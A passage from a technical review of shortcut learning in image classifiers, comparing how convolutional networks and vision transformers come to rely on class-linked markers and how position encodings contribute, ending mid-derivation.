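Nearly all the results on augmentation and filtering come from clean test images, so the networks might still follow a marker if one were present. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) show why this matters in an earlier experiment with a different marker, reported in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. They trained networks on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and drew a horizontal three-pixel line in the upper left corner of some images, red for one class and blue for the other.

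The line is in the same place for both classes, so only its colour predicts the label. The experiment is therefore evidence about shortcuts in general, not about whether an architecture can use location.

Only 30 per cent of the training images had the line. The other 70 per cent encouraged the networks to learn the objects, much as Cutout does when it hides a marker. Even so, both a 56-layer residual network and VGG-11 had very high accuracy when the line matched the class and low accuracy when it had the other class's colour. Learning the object as a fallback did not stop them from following the marker. The networks trained with Cutout or RandAugment could behave in the same way, but finding out would require a test set with the markers swapped between classes.

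Dagaev and colleagues reduced this reliance by changing the training objective. They first trained a very small network, with one convolutional layer of four channels and a classification layer, on the assumption that it could learn little beyond the shortcut. They then gave each training image the weight

w = 1 − p(correct class)

where p is the probability that the small network assigned to the image's label. Images that the small network found easy, which were mostly those with the line, then counted for little in training the large network. After this, the large network was about equally accurate with a matching line, a misleading line and no line.

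The small size of the first network was essential. Its weights separated images with and without the line 91.53 per cent of the time. Weights from a full-sized network did so 70.02 per cent of the time, which is no better than always answering "no line" when 70 per cent of the images have none.

The method also requires some training images without the marker. In the white-square and one-pixel datasets, every training image carries it, so a small network that had learned the shortcut would give all the images similarly low weights. Dagaev and colleagues rescale the weights within each batch, so the images would again count roughly equally and training would favor the shortcut as much as before.

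## Why direct comparisons of the two architectures disagree

The white-square and one-pixel experiments both tie a marker's location to the class, but their results differ on whether architecture matters. In the white-square experiment, Suhail and Sethi found that convolutional networks resisted the shortcut best and transformers worst, so replacing a transformer with a convolutional network should help. Wu and colleagues' one-pixel results imply that the
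 replacement should make little difference, because the accuracy of both architectures fell close to chance on clean images.

The two experiments also differ in many ways that have nothing to do with architecture:

| Design choice | White squares | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 4×4 pixels, white in every class | 1 pixel, with a location and colour chosen for each class |
| Cropping and mirroring in training | not stated | both |
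| Classifier head | not stated | whatever each network normally has |
| Padding | not stated | whatever each network normally has |
| Optimizer and learning rate | optimizer not stated; several rates | different for the two families |
| Accuracy when trained without markers | not stated | 70 to 96% |
| Clean accuracy when trained with markers | bar charts of differences only | 11 to 22%, near chance |

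Within each study, all the networks learned from the same kind of marker. Differences between the markers may therefore help explain why the two studies disagree, but a ranking within one study must come from the networks or their training.

### Markers and cropping

The one-pixel marker is smaller than the white square but carries more information, because its colour also depends on the class. This probably helps explain why every network ended up near chance. The pixel's colour makes it stand out from the photographs, whereas a white square can blend into a bright sky in CIFAR-10.

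Cropping may matter more for the ranking. The usual augmentation for CIFAR-10 adds four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 32×32 window, which shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction. A marker can then land in 9 × 9 = 81 places, or 162 with mirroring. Ten classes would need up to 1,620 places to stay separate, but the image has only 1,024, so their locations will tend to overlap.

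Random cropping probably hurts a transformer's position encoding more than it hurts convolution. If the marker never moves, it always falls on the same patches and comes with the same position vectors. Random shifts spread it over several patches, and the network has to learn that they all indicate the same class. Shifts also disrupt any cue from the marker's alignment with a patch grid or stride. If Suhail and Sethi trained without cropping, their transformers had an easier location cue than Wu and colleagues' transformers did. This could explain some of the disagreement, but neither study tested it by training both with and without cropping.

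### Heads, padding and learning rates

A comparison of architectures can easily become a comparison of classifier heads, as a small demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows. Two networks were trained to tell a plus sign from a circle in a 16×16 image. When the shapes appeared in new positions, a fully connected network did little better than chance, while a convolutional network with global max pooling lost no accuracy. The networks differ in both convolution and pooling, and testing a convolutional network with a flattened head would have shown which was responsible.

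The white-square ranking has the same problem, because Suhail and Sethi do not describe the heads. In the one-pixel study, LeNet-5 flattens its feature maps and the other three convolutional networks pool theirs. LeNet-5 had the highest clean accuracy of the six models, which would be surprising if flattening made the shortcut much worse. But it is much smaller and older than the others, and all the scores are close to chance.

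Neither study varies the padding, although the type of padding largely determined whether the network relied on location in Kayhan and van Gemert's coloured-block task.

The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Wu and colleagues trained the convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate of 0.1, and the transformers with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, at 0.0005. These are sensible choices for each family, but as a result architecture and optimizer always change together.

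Using one learning rate for every network would not make the comparison fairer, because the same rate can suit one network and not another. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues first replaced the class token with an average over patch tokens, their transformer performed very poorly. The learning rate accounted for the whole difference, and the two versions worked about equally well when each had a suitable rate. Suhail and Sethi report that high learning rates increase reliance on the squares in all their networks. If they compared the two architectures at the same nominal rate, that rate may have been effectively high for one and low for the other.

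### Location relative to the object

Even a translation-invariant network can use a marker's location relative to the object if some of its units cover both. Suppose every digit is centred on column 14 of a 28-pixel-wide image, and the white square above it starts at column 4 for zeros and column 12 for ones. The square then starts 10 pixels left of a zero's centre and 2 pixels left of a one's centre, and the network can learn this difference.

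This confound affects the white-square experiment on all four datasets to some extent. MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes are centred, the SVHN label is the middle digit, and CIFAR-10 objects tend to be near the middle. A convolutional network that relies on the squares in these images may not have used the image borders. Cropping does not remove the confound, because it shifts the marker and the object by the same amount.

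Placing the object at random, independently of the marker, makes the distance between them a weaker cue to the class. Suppose the canvas is 64 pixels wide, the marker is a square that starts at column 4 for a zero and column 12 for a one, and the digit's centre is equally often at column 30, 38, 46 or 54. The square then starts 26, 34, 42 or 50 pixels to the left of a zero's centre and 18, 26, 34 or 42 pixels to the left of a one's. Three of the four distances in each class also occur in the other, so a rule based on distance alone is right only 62.5 per cent of the time, while a rule based on the square's position in the frame is always right.

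A test on centred data can also separate the two rules, if the canvas leaves enough room to shift the image. For example, the test can place the square 10 pixels left of the centre of a three, where it would be for a zero, and then shift the whole picture 8 pixels right. The square now starts at column 12, where it would be for a one. A network that answers "three" has used the object, one that answers "zero" has used the square's location relative to the object, and one that answers "one" has used the square's place in the frame.

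### When the accuracy difference hides a difference

Suhail and Sethi rank their networks by accuracy difference. The following invented numbers show how two networks can tie on this measure and still behave very differently when the marker points to a wrong class:

| Invented example | Matched | Clean | Accuracy difference | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 99% | 54% | 45 points | 9% |
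| Network B | 99% | 54% | 45 points | 49% |

Network A relies on the marker's location to classify 90 per cent of images. Without the marker, it still classifies half of those images correctly. Network B relies on location for only 50 per cent of images, but without the marker its accuracy on those images falls to chance. (In the simple model given earlier, A has q = 0.9, a = 0.9 and c = 0.5, and B has q = 0.5, a = 0.98 and c = 0.1.) A misplaced marker would mislead A almost twice as often as B.

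The choice of measure can reverse which of two real classifiers appears to rely more on a shortcut. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and made it match the class during training. They fitted simple classifiers to features from six pretrained networks and to raw pixels, using either normal or degraded training images. Removing the texture lowered accuracy, averaged over these seven sets of features, by 64 percentage points after normal training and 71 after degraded training. By this measure, degraded training produced heavier reliance on the texture. But when the texture and object belonged to different classes, the normally trained classifiers predicted the texture's class 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for those trained on degraded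 images.

This comparison shows that the white-square ranking could change with a swapped test set. It does not show that the ranking is wrong, because the cue is texture and the comparison is between training conditions. Wu and colleagues used a swapped test set, but only on ResNet-18.

### Comparisons that use other cues

Several studies compare convolutional networks and vision transformers on shortcuts that do not depend on location. These studies show how much their ranking can change even when the architectures stay the same, but they can't show whether a position encoding exposes a marker to the model.

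Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a small handwritten digit into the upper left corner of each CIFAR-10 image. The digit matched the class in 127 of every 128 training images. Because the digit never moves, its position doesn't reveal the class, and a network has to recognize the digit to use the shortcut. The test images have random digits, which usually match a wrong class, so the test resembles a swapped test set more than a clean one.

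They trained three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and the more recent ConvNeXt-T) and a small vision transformer, DeiT-Ti. They replaced VGG-11's usual flattened head with global average pooling, so all three convolutional networks pool their features. Each cell in the table gives the test error after training with random digits, followed by the error after training with digits that predict the class:

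| Network | Pretrained, strong digit | From scratch, faint digit | From scratch, strong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% → 17.5% | 18.4% → 25.2% | 18.7% → 63.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 6.7% → 35.1% | 7.0% → 48.4% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% → 52.4% | 6.7% → 46.1% | 7.0% → 57.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% → 11.6% | – | – |

Among the networks trained from scratch, the transformer had the lowest final error with a faint digit and the highest with a strong one. When the strong-digit results are scored by the increase in error instead, VGG-11 ranks highest, because the transformer was already wrong on nearly 19 per cent of images without the shortcut. The pretrained convolutional networks ranged from 11.6 to 52.4 per cent, with the transformer between them, so knowing only that a network is convolutional reveals little about how it will respond to this cue.

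Tsoy and Konstantinov also repeated the training from scratch with both optimizers. With a faint digit, the transformer's error rose by 6.8 points under AdamW but only 0.9 under SGD. However, its error under SGD was already much higher before the rise, at 27.8 per cent, so it may have learned less overall, including how to read the faint digit.

Their main aim was to find out which layers are responsible. They divided each network into six blocks and trained pairs of networks that shared some blocks, one on images with the shortcut and one on images without it. In the pretrained transformer, the first three blocks accounted for about 81 per cent of the encoding of the strong digit, compared with 39 per cent in ResNet-18 and 19 per cent in VGG-11. The families therefore process the cue at different depths. In all four networks, most of the loss of useful object features occurred in the last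 block.

Pretraining can also reverse a ranking. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many images, a transformer with 22 million parameters reached 85.5 per cent and a convolutional network with 24 million reached 75.1. After pretraining on ordinary ImageNet, the transformer reached 46.7 per cent and the convolutional network 63.5.

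Ghosal and colleagues also trained the two architectures differently, fine-tuning the transformers at ten times the learning rate of the convolutional networks and for two to four times as many steps. They found that longer fine-tuning improved a transformer's accuracy on the rare combinations of bird and background, so the extra steps may have helped the transformers.

They attribute the well-pretrained transformers' advantage to learning better from these rare combinations. If that is correct, the advantage may not carry over to the white-square and one-pixel experiments, where the marker matches the class in every training image and there are no exceptions to learn from.

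Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, gave all their networks the same optimizer, learning rate and number of training passes, after pretraining on ordinary ImageNet. Besides Waterbirds, they used ISIC, a collection of skin photographs in which coloured calibration patches appear only beside benign lesions. For the test, they inserted patches beside malignant lesions. The cue is whether a patch is present, wherever it lies. The worst-group accuracies were:

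| Network | Waterbirds | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 46% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% |
| ResNeXt | 70% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65% | 16% |
| DeiT | 66% | 12% |

On Waterbirds, the two transformers fall within the range of the convolutional networks. On ISIC they do worst, but the score reflects both reliance on the patch and the difficulty of recognising malignant lesions at all. ResNet-18 identified only 57 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch, so the patch itself lowered its score by 20 points. Le and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the transformers.

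Ghosal and colleagues also tested similar networks on Waterbirds, with the same pretraining data. The two studies report almost the same score for a 50-layer residual network, 63 and 63.5 per cent. For DeiT, one reports 66 per cent and the other between 42 and 47 per cent, depending on model size. That difference of about 20 points is larger than the gap between the families in either study's comparison of these networks. It most likely comes from the fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and image resolution.

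Le and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of two of the networks, using data in which the patch no longer predicted the class. Worst-group accuracy on ISIC rose from 37 to 71 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 16 to 76 per cent for ViT-B/16. The transformer had evidently learned enough about the lesions to classify most of them, but gave the patch too much weight. Low accuracy on images with a misleading patch is therefore weak evidence that an architecture has failed to learn the object.

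Unequal pairings still occur in recent work. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compares a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. This pairing is reasonable for testing methods of reducing shortcuts, which is the paper's aim, but the transformer's stronger starting performance is not evidence about architecture. One of the cues is a coloured square that is always in the upper left corner, so again location does not predict the class.

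### An experiment that would separate the causes

To decide between the explanations, an experiment would need to change one component at a time in otherwise similar networks. Eight convolutional networks could cover every combination of zero or circular padding, a pooled or flattened head, and coordinate channels or none. Six transformers could combine no position encoding, an absolute one or a rotary one with a pooled or flattened head. Flattening gives each location its own weights in both a transformer and a convolutional network, so the two types of head would be comparable across the families.

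All 14 networks would train from scratch on the same images. Each image would contain the same white square, placed independently of the object. The square's ten possible positions would be spaced by whole multiples of both the transformers' patch width and the convolutional networks' total stride, so that no network could infer the square's location from how it lined up with the sampling grid.

The networks should have similar numbers of parameters and similar accuracy on a control dataset in which the square's position is random. Using this control instead of unmarked images ensures that every network has been trained on images with a square. The task would have to be easy enough for all of them to do well. On photographs, some versions would start at a disadvantage. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a transformer scored 61.4 per cent on ImageNet without position embeddings and 64.2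 per cent with them. If a network cannot match the others in both size and accuracy, the researchers could train two versions of it, one matched on size and the other on accuracy.

In a better comparison, researchers would tune each network's learning rate on the control dataset, then repeat the main experiment at higher and lower rates with both SGD and AdamW. They would also vary the square's brightness from barely visible to white, because the networks cannot be ranked if they all follow the marker. On swapped images, they would count how often each network chooses the class indicated by the square. The brightness at which this happens half the time would be a better basis for comparison than accuracy at one arbitrary brightness. Images with the square but no recognisable object, like the shortcut-only images of Dembinsky and colleagues, would show whether a network had learned the location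 rule at all.

If transformers rely on location because of position encodings, removing the encodings should sharply reduce that reliance in versions with a pooled head. If convolutional networks get location from image borders, circular padding should sharply reduce their reliance on it in pooled versions without coordinate channels. Neither change should matter much with a flattened head, which has access to location anyway. If cue strength and training matter most, changing the marker's brightness or the learning rate should shift the results more than either change to the networks, and which family relies more on location should depend on the settings the researchers chose.

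## Whether position encodings cause the transformer's reliance on location

Showing that position encodings cause a transformer's positional shortcuts requires evidence that the network's internal states carry the location of each patch, that its predictions depend on that information, and that a network trained without the encoding relies less on location. Several studies support the first two claims for ordinary photographs. The main evidence on the third is the white-square experiment, but Suhail and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how their transformers without encodings behaved.

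The algebra given earlier shows that a transformer without a position encoding can't locate a marker that exactly fills one patch and covers only black cells. With such a marker, any gap between matched and swapped accuracy must depend on the encoding. This isn't guaranteed if the marker spans several patches.

### Markers that straddle the patch grid

The fragments of such a marker reveal part of its location. Take 28×28 digits and 4×4 patches, and suppose an experimenter places ten 4×4 squares, five along the top edge and five along the bottom, starting at columns 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The remainder after dividing the starting column by four determines how the grid cuts each square:

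| Starting column | Remainder | White columns in one patch | White columns in the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all four | none |
| 5 | 1 | last three | first one |
| 10 | 2 | last two | first two |
| 15 | 3 | last one | first three |
| 20 | 0 | all four | none |

The top squares start at row 0 and the bottom ones at row 24. Both are multiples of four, so each bottom square produces the same fragments as the one above it. A transformer without an encoding can therefore sort the ten classes into four groups, one with four classes and three with two. If it uses only the fragments, it can get one class right in each group, which gives 40 per cent accuracy. Small changes to the layout make a large difference, even if no square touches the digit:

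| Starting columns | Starting rows | Distinguishable groups | Best accuracy from fragments alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 | 0 and 24 | 1 | 10% |
| 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0 and 24 | 4 | 40% |
| 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0 and 22 | 8 | 80% |

With the last layout, a transformer without position encodings could follow the marker on most images, so an experimenter who hadn't checked the alignment might conclude that the encodings hardly matter.

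Random cropping weakens this cue. The usual CIFAR-10 cropping allows nine horizontal shifts. Three leave the remainder unchanged and two produce each of the other three remainders, so the fragments carry little information about the original column.

A one-pixel marker cannot fill a 4×4 patch. It can occupy any of 16 positions within the patch, and the other 15 pixels still show the surrounding scene. If they show sky, the marker is probably near the top of the photograph. Removing the position encoding therefore removes less location information here than it would with aligned white squares.

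### What transformers learn without an encoding

Removing the position encoding does little harm to ordinary image recognition. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that a transformer without the encoding classified ImageNet photographs reasonably well and was less sensitive to the order of the patches. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), removing the encoding lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, while swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels, the same pairs in every image, lowered it by 25.2 points. Most of the spatial detail that these classifiers needed was evidently inside the patches, where the pixel swaps destroyed it. However, a photograph usually contains plenty of evidence about its class besides location, so the small losses from removing the encoding are weak evidence about tasks in which location alone identifies the class.

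A network without an encoding can still develop some spatial organisation. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, trained small transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with several encodings and with none. To measure the organisation, Mannes compared every pair of patches in two ways: by the similarity S of their internal states and by their distance D on the grid, counted in rows plus columns. The score is a rank correlation:

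spatial structure = Spearman correlation of S and −D

The score is close to 1 if nearby patches have similar states and close to 0 if the similarity between patches does not depend on distance. Even untrained networks without a position encoding scored between 0.57 and 0.64, because neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike.

Mannes then shuffled the patches of each image while leaving the position signals in place. The score fell to almost zero in trained networks without an encoding, but stayed well above zero in networks with learned absolute embeddings, rotary encodings or sinusoidal encodings (fixed sine waves that mark each location). In the networks without an encoding, the spatial structure had therefore come entirely from the content of the patches. Such content can't reveal the location of a white square that fills its patch, because the square looks the same everywhere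 and hides the scene beneath it.

Mannes also trained a network with position embeddings while shuffling the patches into a new random order at every training step. This network could not learn which embedding belonged to which location, and after training it behaved much like a network with no encoding. Shuffling would be a useful control in a marker experiment because it removes only the embeddings' link to location, whereas deleting the encoding also removes some of the network's parameters.

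### Position-SHAP

Bruintjes and van Gemert devised Position-SHAP to measure how much a trained transformer uses its position embedding. It builds on Kernel SHAP, which approximates a network's output for one image as a sum of contributions from its input features. Kernel SHAP replaces many different subsets of the features with background values, usually their averages over other images, records how the output changes, and fits the contributions by weighted regression.

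This doesn't work directly for a position embedding. The embedding is the same for every image, so replacing it with its average over images changes nothing. Bruintjes and van Gemert instead shuffle the embedding's vectors among the patches, so that each patch receives a vector from some other location. If φ_P is the resulting contribution of the embedding and φ_I that of the image, then

Position-SHAP = φ_P / (φ_P + φ_I)

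For example, contributions of 0.2 and 0.6 give a Position-SHAP of 0.25. The ratio represents a share only if both contributions are positive. The researchers average it over the test images that the network classifies correctly.

Bruintjes and van Gemert checked the measure on CIFAR-10-Position, in which only some classes have a fixed corner. A transformer trained on this dataset had higher Position-SHAP scores for those classes (p < 0.01), although the two sets of scores overlapped. (The paper counts eight classes with a fixed corner and eight without, but the dataset has only ten classes.) They point out that a transformer needs its position embedding for every image, because the embedding also indicates which patches are neighbours.

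A position embedding has two uses. It identifies each patch's location, such as "top left", and it lets the network relate patches to one another, as it must to recognise a shape that spans several of them. A positional shortcut depends on the first use. Position-SHAP combines both uses in one number, so a high score isn't proof of a shortcut.

The researchers then trained transformers on five ordinary datasets. Scores were lowest on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in which the camera's position is unrelated to the type of land, and highest on SVHN, where the task is to name the middle digit. Training without the position embedding improved accuracy on EuroSAT and greatly reduced it on SVHN. Networks trained on three photograph collections, in which the object is often but not always central, had scores in between and lost a moderate amount of accuracy without the embedding. Transformers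 therefore seem to use the embedding more when location is more informative, as the shortcut explanation requires. But location is a legitimate cue in SVHN, and the networks trained on that dataset had no equally good alternative.

Augmenting the training images by rotating, shifting or rescaling them lowered the Position-SHAP scores. It raised accuracy on datasets where location mattered little and reduced it on the others. The lower scores support the suggestion that random cropping, which the one-pixel study used, weakens a transformer's location cue.

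Replacing average pooling with a class token raised Position-SHAP on some datasets and had unpredictable effects on accuracy. But average pooling alone does not make a transformer translation invariant. *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (2021) found that networks with absolute encodings gained little from average pooling, and attributed this to the encodings having already broken the invariance.

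Bruintjes and van Gemert combined these findings into recommended settings. On EuroSAT, removing the embedding, pooling the tokens and augmenting spatially raised accuracy from 90.7 to 92.4 per cent. On SVHN, keeping the embedding, adding a class token and avoiding spatial augmentation raised it from 90.9 to 94.8 per cent. Because several settings changed together, these gains do not isolate the encoding's effect. Position-SHAP is also slow to compute, taking more than 11 hours on the CIFAR-10-Position test set, which the network could classify in eight seconds.

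### Letting training set the strength of the encoding

Bruintjes and van Gemert also proposed Auto-PE, which lets the network learn how strongly to apply its encoding. For an absolute embedding, the token from cell i becomes

z_i = E x_i + γ p_i

where γ is a single learned number that starts at 0.5. At γ = 0, the embedding disappears. For rotary encodings, each attention layer has its own γ, which multiplies the rotation angles. The test accuracies on three of the datasets were:

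| Dataset | Absolute | Absolute with Auto-PE | Rotary | Rotary with Auto-PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 90.7% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 77.2% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| SVHN | 94.9% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 97.6% |

The differences due to Auto-PE are small, but the learned strengths vary by dataset. Training nearly always shrank the embedding, most of all on datasets where location mattered little. With rotary encodings, the angles became smaller on EuroSAT and larger on SVHN.

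Auto-PE is therefore unlikely to prevent a positional shortcut. It weakens the encoding when location is unhelpful during training, but placing the marker at a class-specific location makes location perfectly predictive of the class, so training would be unlikely to lower γ. However, γ might help detect the shortcut. If it were much higher after training with class-specific marker locations than with random ones, the network would probably have learned to use the marker's location.

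The rotary results on EuroSAT also complicate any experiment that removes an encoding. A patch's absolute position is useless for this dataset, yet rotary encodings did better than absolute ones and slightly better than the recommended settings without an embedding, presumably because they helped the transformer relate nearby patches. Removing the encoding takes away this ability too, which can make objects harder to recognise. The transformer might then rely more on whatever remains of the marker cue, such as the fragments cut by the patch grid, and the experimenter would underestimate the encoding's role.

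### Moving position information inside a trained network

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) looked for location information inside trained networks and then altered it. They studied four networks with absolute embeddings and four with rotary encodings, all with 12 layers and a 14×14 grid of patches.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens entering the third layer of each network with absolute embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each token from a few features in a large dictionary, in this case at most 64 of 3,840. The researchers searched for features active mainly in certain rows or columns and found between 18 and 24 per network. In one network, nine row features and nine column features each covered a band one or two patches wide, and together they covered the grid in order. The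 bands stayed in place when the researchers shuffled the image content, so the features depended on a patch's position rather than its content.

To test whether classification depended on these features, Mannes and colleagues exchanged them between patches without altering the pixels. In one version, each patch received the features of the same location in another image. This changed where the features came from but not the location they indicated. In the other version, patches within the same image exchanged features, so the indicated locations were wrong. Three of the networks could classify images, and the table labels them by their training recipes:

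| Edit | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Features from the same location in another image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Features from other locations in the same image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Position features set to zero | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Similarly active features without location set to zero | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |
| Entire position embedding set to zero | 24.9% | 28.3% | 40.0% |

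Wrong locations reduced performance by 24 to 31 points more than the control exchange did. They also reduced it more than missing locations did, much as a swapped marker should mislead a network more than an absent one. This is strong evidence that the networks use the location information they carry. In one case, the edit changed the prediction for a coffee pot to "water jug", although the image was the same.

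The last row and the loss of about 1.5 points reported for networks trained without an encoding look inconsistent because the two experiments measure different things. A network trained without an encoding can learn other ways to recognise objects, while a trained network cannot adapt when its embedding is removed. Editing a trained network therefore shows what it depends on, but retraining is needed to show whether the encoding made it learn a shortcut that it would otherwise have avoided.

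In the earlier study, Mannes also weakened absolute embeddings gradually, by multiplying them by a factor α after training. The "structure gained" column gives the rise in spatial structure across the first layer, with the patches shuffled. The last column gives the proportion of the network's accuracy that heavy JPEG compression destroyed:

| α | Structure gained | Accuracy lost to compression |
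|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 65% |

Most of the extra damage occurred while the spatial structure was disappearing. But weakening the embedding also gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, and Mannes acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. The same procedure could be used to test whether a network trained with a marker shifts its predictions from the marker's class to the object's as α falls.

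How accurately location can be read from a network's final layer can be a misleading measure of how much the network uses location. Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted linear models that predict each patch's coordinates from its final features. On microscope images, which have no natural top or bottom, the predictions explained 97 per cent of the variation in the coordinates for DINOv3 and 86 per cent for a small DINOv2, but only 7 per cent for a transformer trained with ImageNet labels. In the supervised network studied by Mannes and colleagues, a linear model could identify a patch's exact location almost perfectly at the third layer but only 8.1 per cent of the time at the last. Yet this network lost about 25 points when its position features were wrong, so it must have used location before discarding it.

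### How rotary networks obtain absolute location

A rotary encoding gives every layer the offsets between patches but not their absolute positions. Mannes and colleagues found no small set of row and column features in the rotary networks, so they altered the rotations instead. Half of the rotations in each attention head depend on the patch's row and half on its column. When they switched off the row rotations throughout a network, a linear model could identify a patch's row barely better than chance, but it could still identify the column about as well as before. Switching off the column rotations had the opposite effect.

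Location information can return in rotary transformers after an experimenter removes it. With the rotations off in the first six layers and on in the rest, the last layer regained between 50 and 71 per cent of the spatial structure. By contrast, in networks with absolute embeddings, spatial structure stayed low after the researchers set the position features to zero, because no later layer adds the embedding again. Blocking a rotary transformer's access to location therefore requires disabling the rotations in every layer. In one network, accuracy fell from 84.6 to 70.5 per cent with the rotations off in the first six layers, and to 38.8 per cent with all of them off.

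If rotations encode only offsets, absolute location must come from somewhere else. Mannes and colleagues tested how well a linear model could identify a patch's row or column early in the network. A random guess among the 14 rows or columns would be right 7.1 per cent of the time. The model was right 95 to 100 per cent of the time for patches at the border but only 14 to 56 per cent of the time in the interior, where accuracy fell steadily with distance from the edge. The networks' class tokens and other extra tokens explain only part of this, because accuracy at the border was still 72 to 91 per cent when the researchers stopped the patches from attending to them.

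A row of five identical patches shows how a border can become visible to attention. Add a class token, and suppose that one attention head gives a score of 5 to the patch one step to the left and 0 to everything else. For patches 2 to 5, the class token receives a weight of

1 / (e⁵ + 5) ≈ 0.007

Patch 1, the leftmost, has no left neighbour, so all six tokens score 0 and the class token receives a weight of 1/6. Patch 1 therefore takes in about 25 times as much of the class token as each of the other patches does. In the next layer, this difference can pass to patch 2 from its left neighbour, and the information can spread inwards.

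The example fails without the class token because the attention weights always sum to one, and every weighted average of identical patches gives the same result. In a photograph the patches differ, so an inner patch receives mostly its neighbour's content while the edge patch receives a blend of the whole row. This may be why the border remained readable when the researchers blocked the extra tokens, though they did not establish the mechanism.

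### How far the parallel with convolution goes

Read-outs by Islam and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks also recover absolute location from the image border, but these networks rely on padding and on content pushed out of the frame. Attention involves neither, and changes at the border only because some offsets have no patch to attend to. One attention layer can in principle connect a central patch to every edge, while a convolutional filter covers only a few pixels at a time. Even so, location became harder to read farther from the border in the rotary networks.

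Both kinds of network should lose this cue if opposite edges become neighbours, as they do with circular padding. Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the encoding in DINOv2 with a version of ALiBi that measures distance as if the image wrapped around, so every patch has the same set of distances to the others. After further training with this encoding, a linear model could no longer recover location from the final features on the microscope images, and the network labelled the parts of ordinary photographs about as well as before. An equivalent change to a rotary encoding would be to choose angles that complete a whole number of turns across the grid.

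Pawlowsky and colleagues also trained a single attention layer to output the coordinates of each cell in a fixed grid of random values. It succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings but failed with ALiBi or no encoding. This confirms that a rotary encoding can yield absolute location, but not that the border is the only source of that information. Because the grid's values never changed, the layer could have used a distinctive cell as a landmark and measured offsets from it. A rotary transformer could similarly use a centred digit as a landmark and learn where the white square lies relative to it.

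If the border is the main source, rotary transformers should follow markers near the edge more readily than markers near the centre. The read-outs don't show how large the difference would be, because they require identifying one row out of 14, while a network that learns a positional shortcut only has to distinguish as many places as there are classes, and those places may be far apart.

### A theory of how training finds spatial structure

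The experiments on trained networks do not explain why training would produce spatial organisation. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, analyse this question for an artificial task with two classes. Each image's patches are divided into fixed groups. In one randomly chosen group, every patch contains a feature whose sign gives the class. Patches in the other groups occasionally contain the same feature with a random sign, and these random features can outnumber the informative ones. Jelassi and colleagues prove that any model that simply adds up the evidence from the whole image is therefore wrong at least one time in eight.

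They study a one-layer transformer with "positional attention", in which the attention weights depend on the position encodings and not on the image. Its output is

F(X) = Σ_i σ(D Σ_j S_ij ⟨v, X_j⟩)

where D is the number of patches, X_j is the content of patch j, v is a learned vector that detects the feature, and S_ij is the attention weight from patch i to patch j. The function σ is increasing and preserves the sign of its input. The sign of F gives the predicted class.

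The proof follows training by gradient descent through three stages. At first, v aligns with the feature while the attention weights barely change. The network then resembles the simple additive model, whose errors increase the attention weights between patches of the same group much faster than the other weights. Once the network can combine evidence within groups, v continues to grow and the errors become rare. The researchers also prove that a different transformer could solve the task without learning the groups, so the task does not require the spatial structure that training produces.

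They also tested the idea on real images. When they rearranged the tiles of every CIFAR-100 image in the same way, two convolutional networks lost much of their accuracy, especially with small tiles, while a transformer performed as well as before. The transformer's learned position encodings looked disordered until the researchers reversed the rearrangement, after which they showed the original neighbourhoods. On ImageNet, a transformer with positional attention reached 68.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.9 for an ordinary one. A transformer can therefore achieve most of its usual performance with attention based on location alone, although the theorem covers only a single layer and data of a special form. On random data without such structure, a transformer learned to classify without recovering the groups.

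This theory explains how an encoding helps to relate patches, but a positional shortcut needs addresses. In fact, the simplified model cannot learn the most basic version of the shortcut. Suppose the image is blank, with every X_j equal to zero, except for a marker m in patch k. Then

F(X) = Σ_i σ(D S_ik ⟨v, m⟩)

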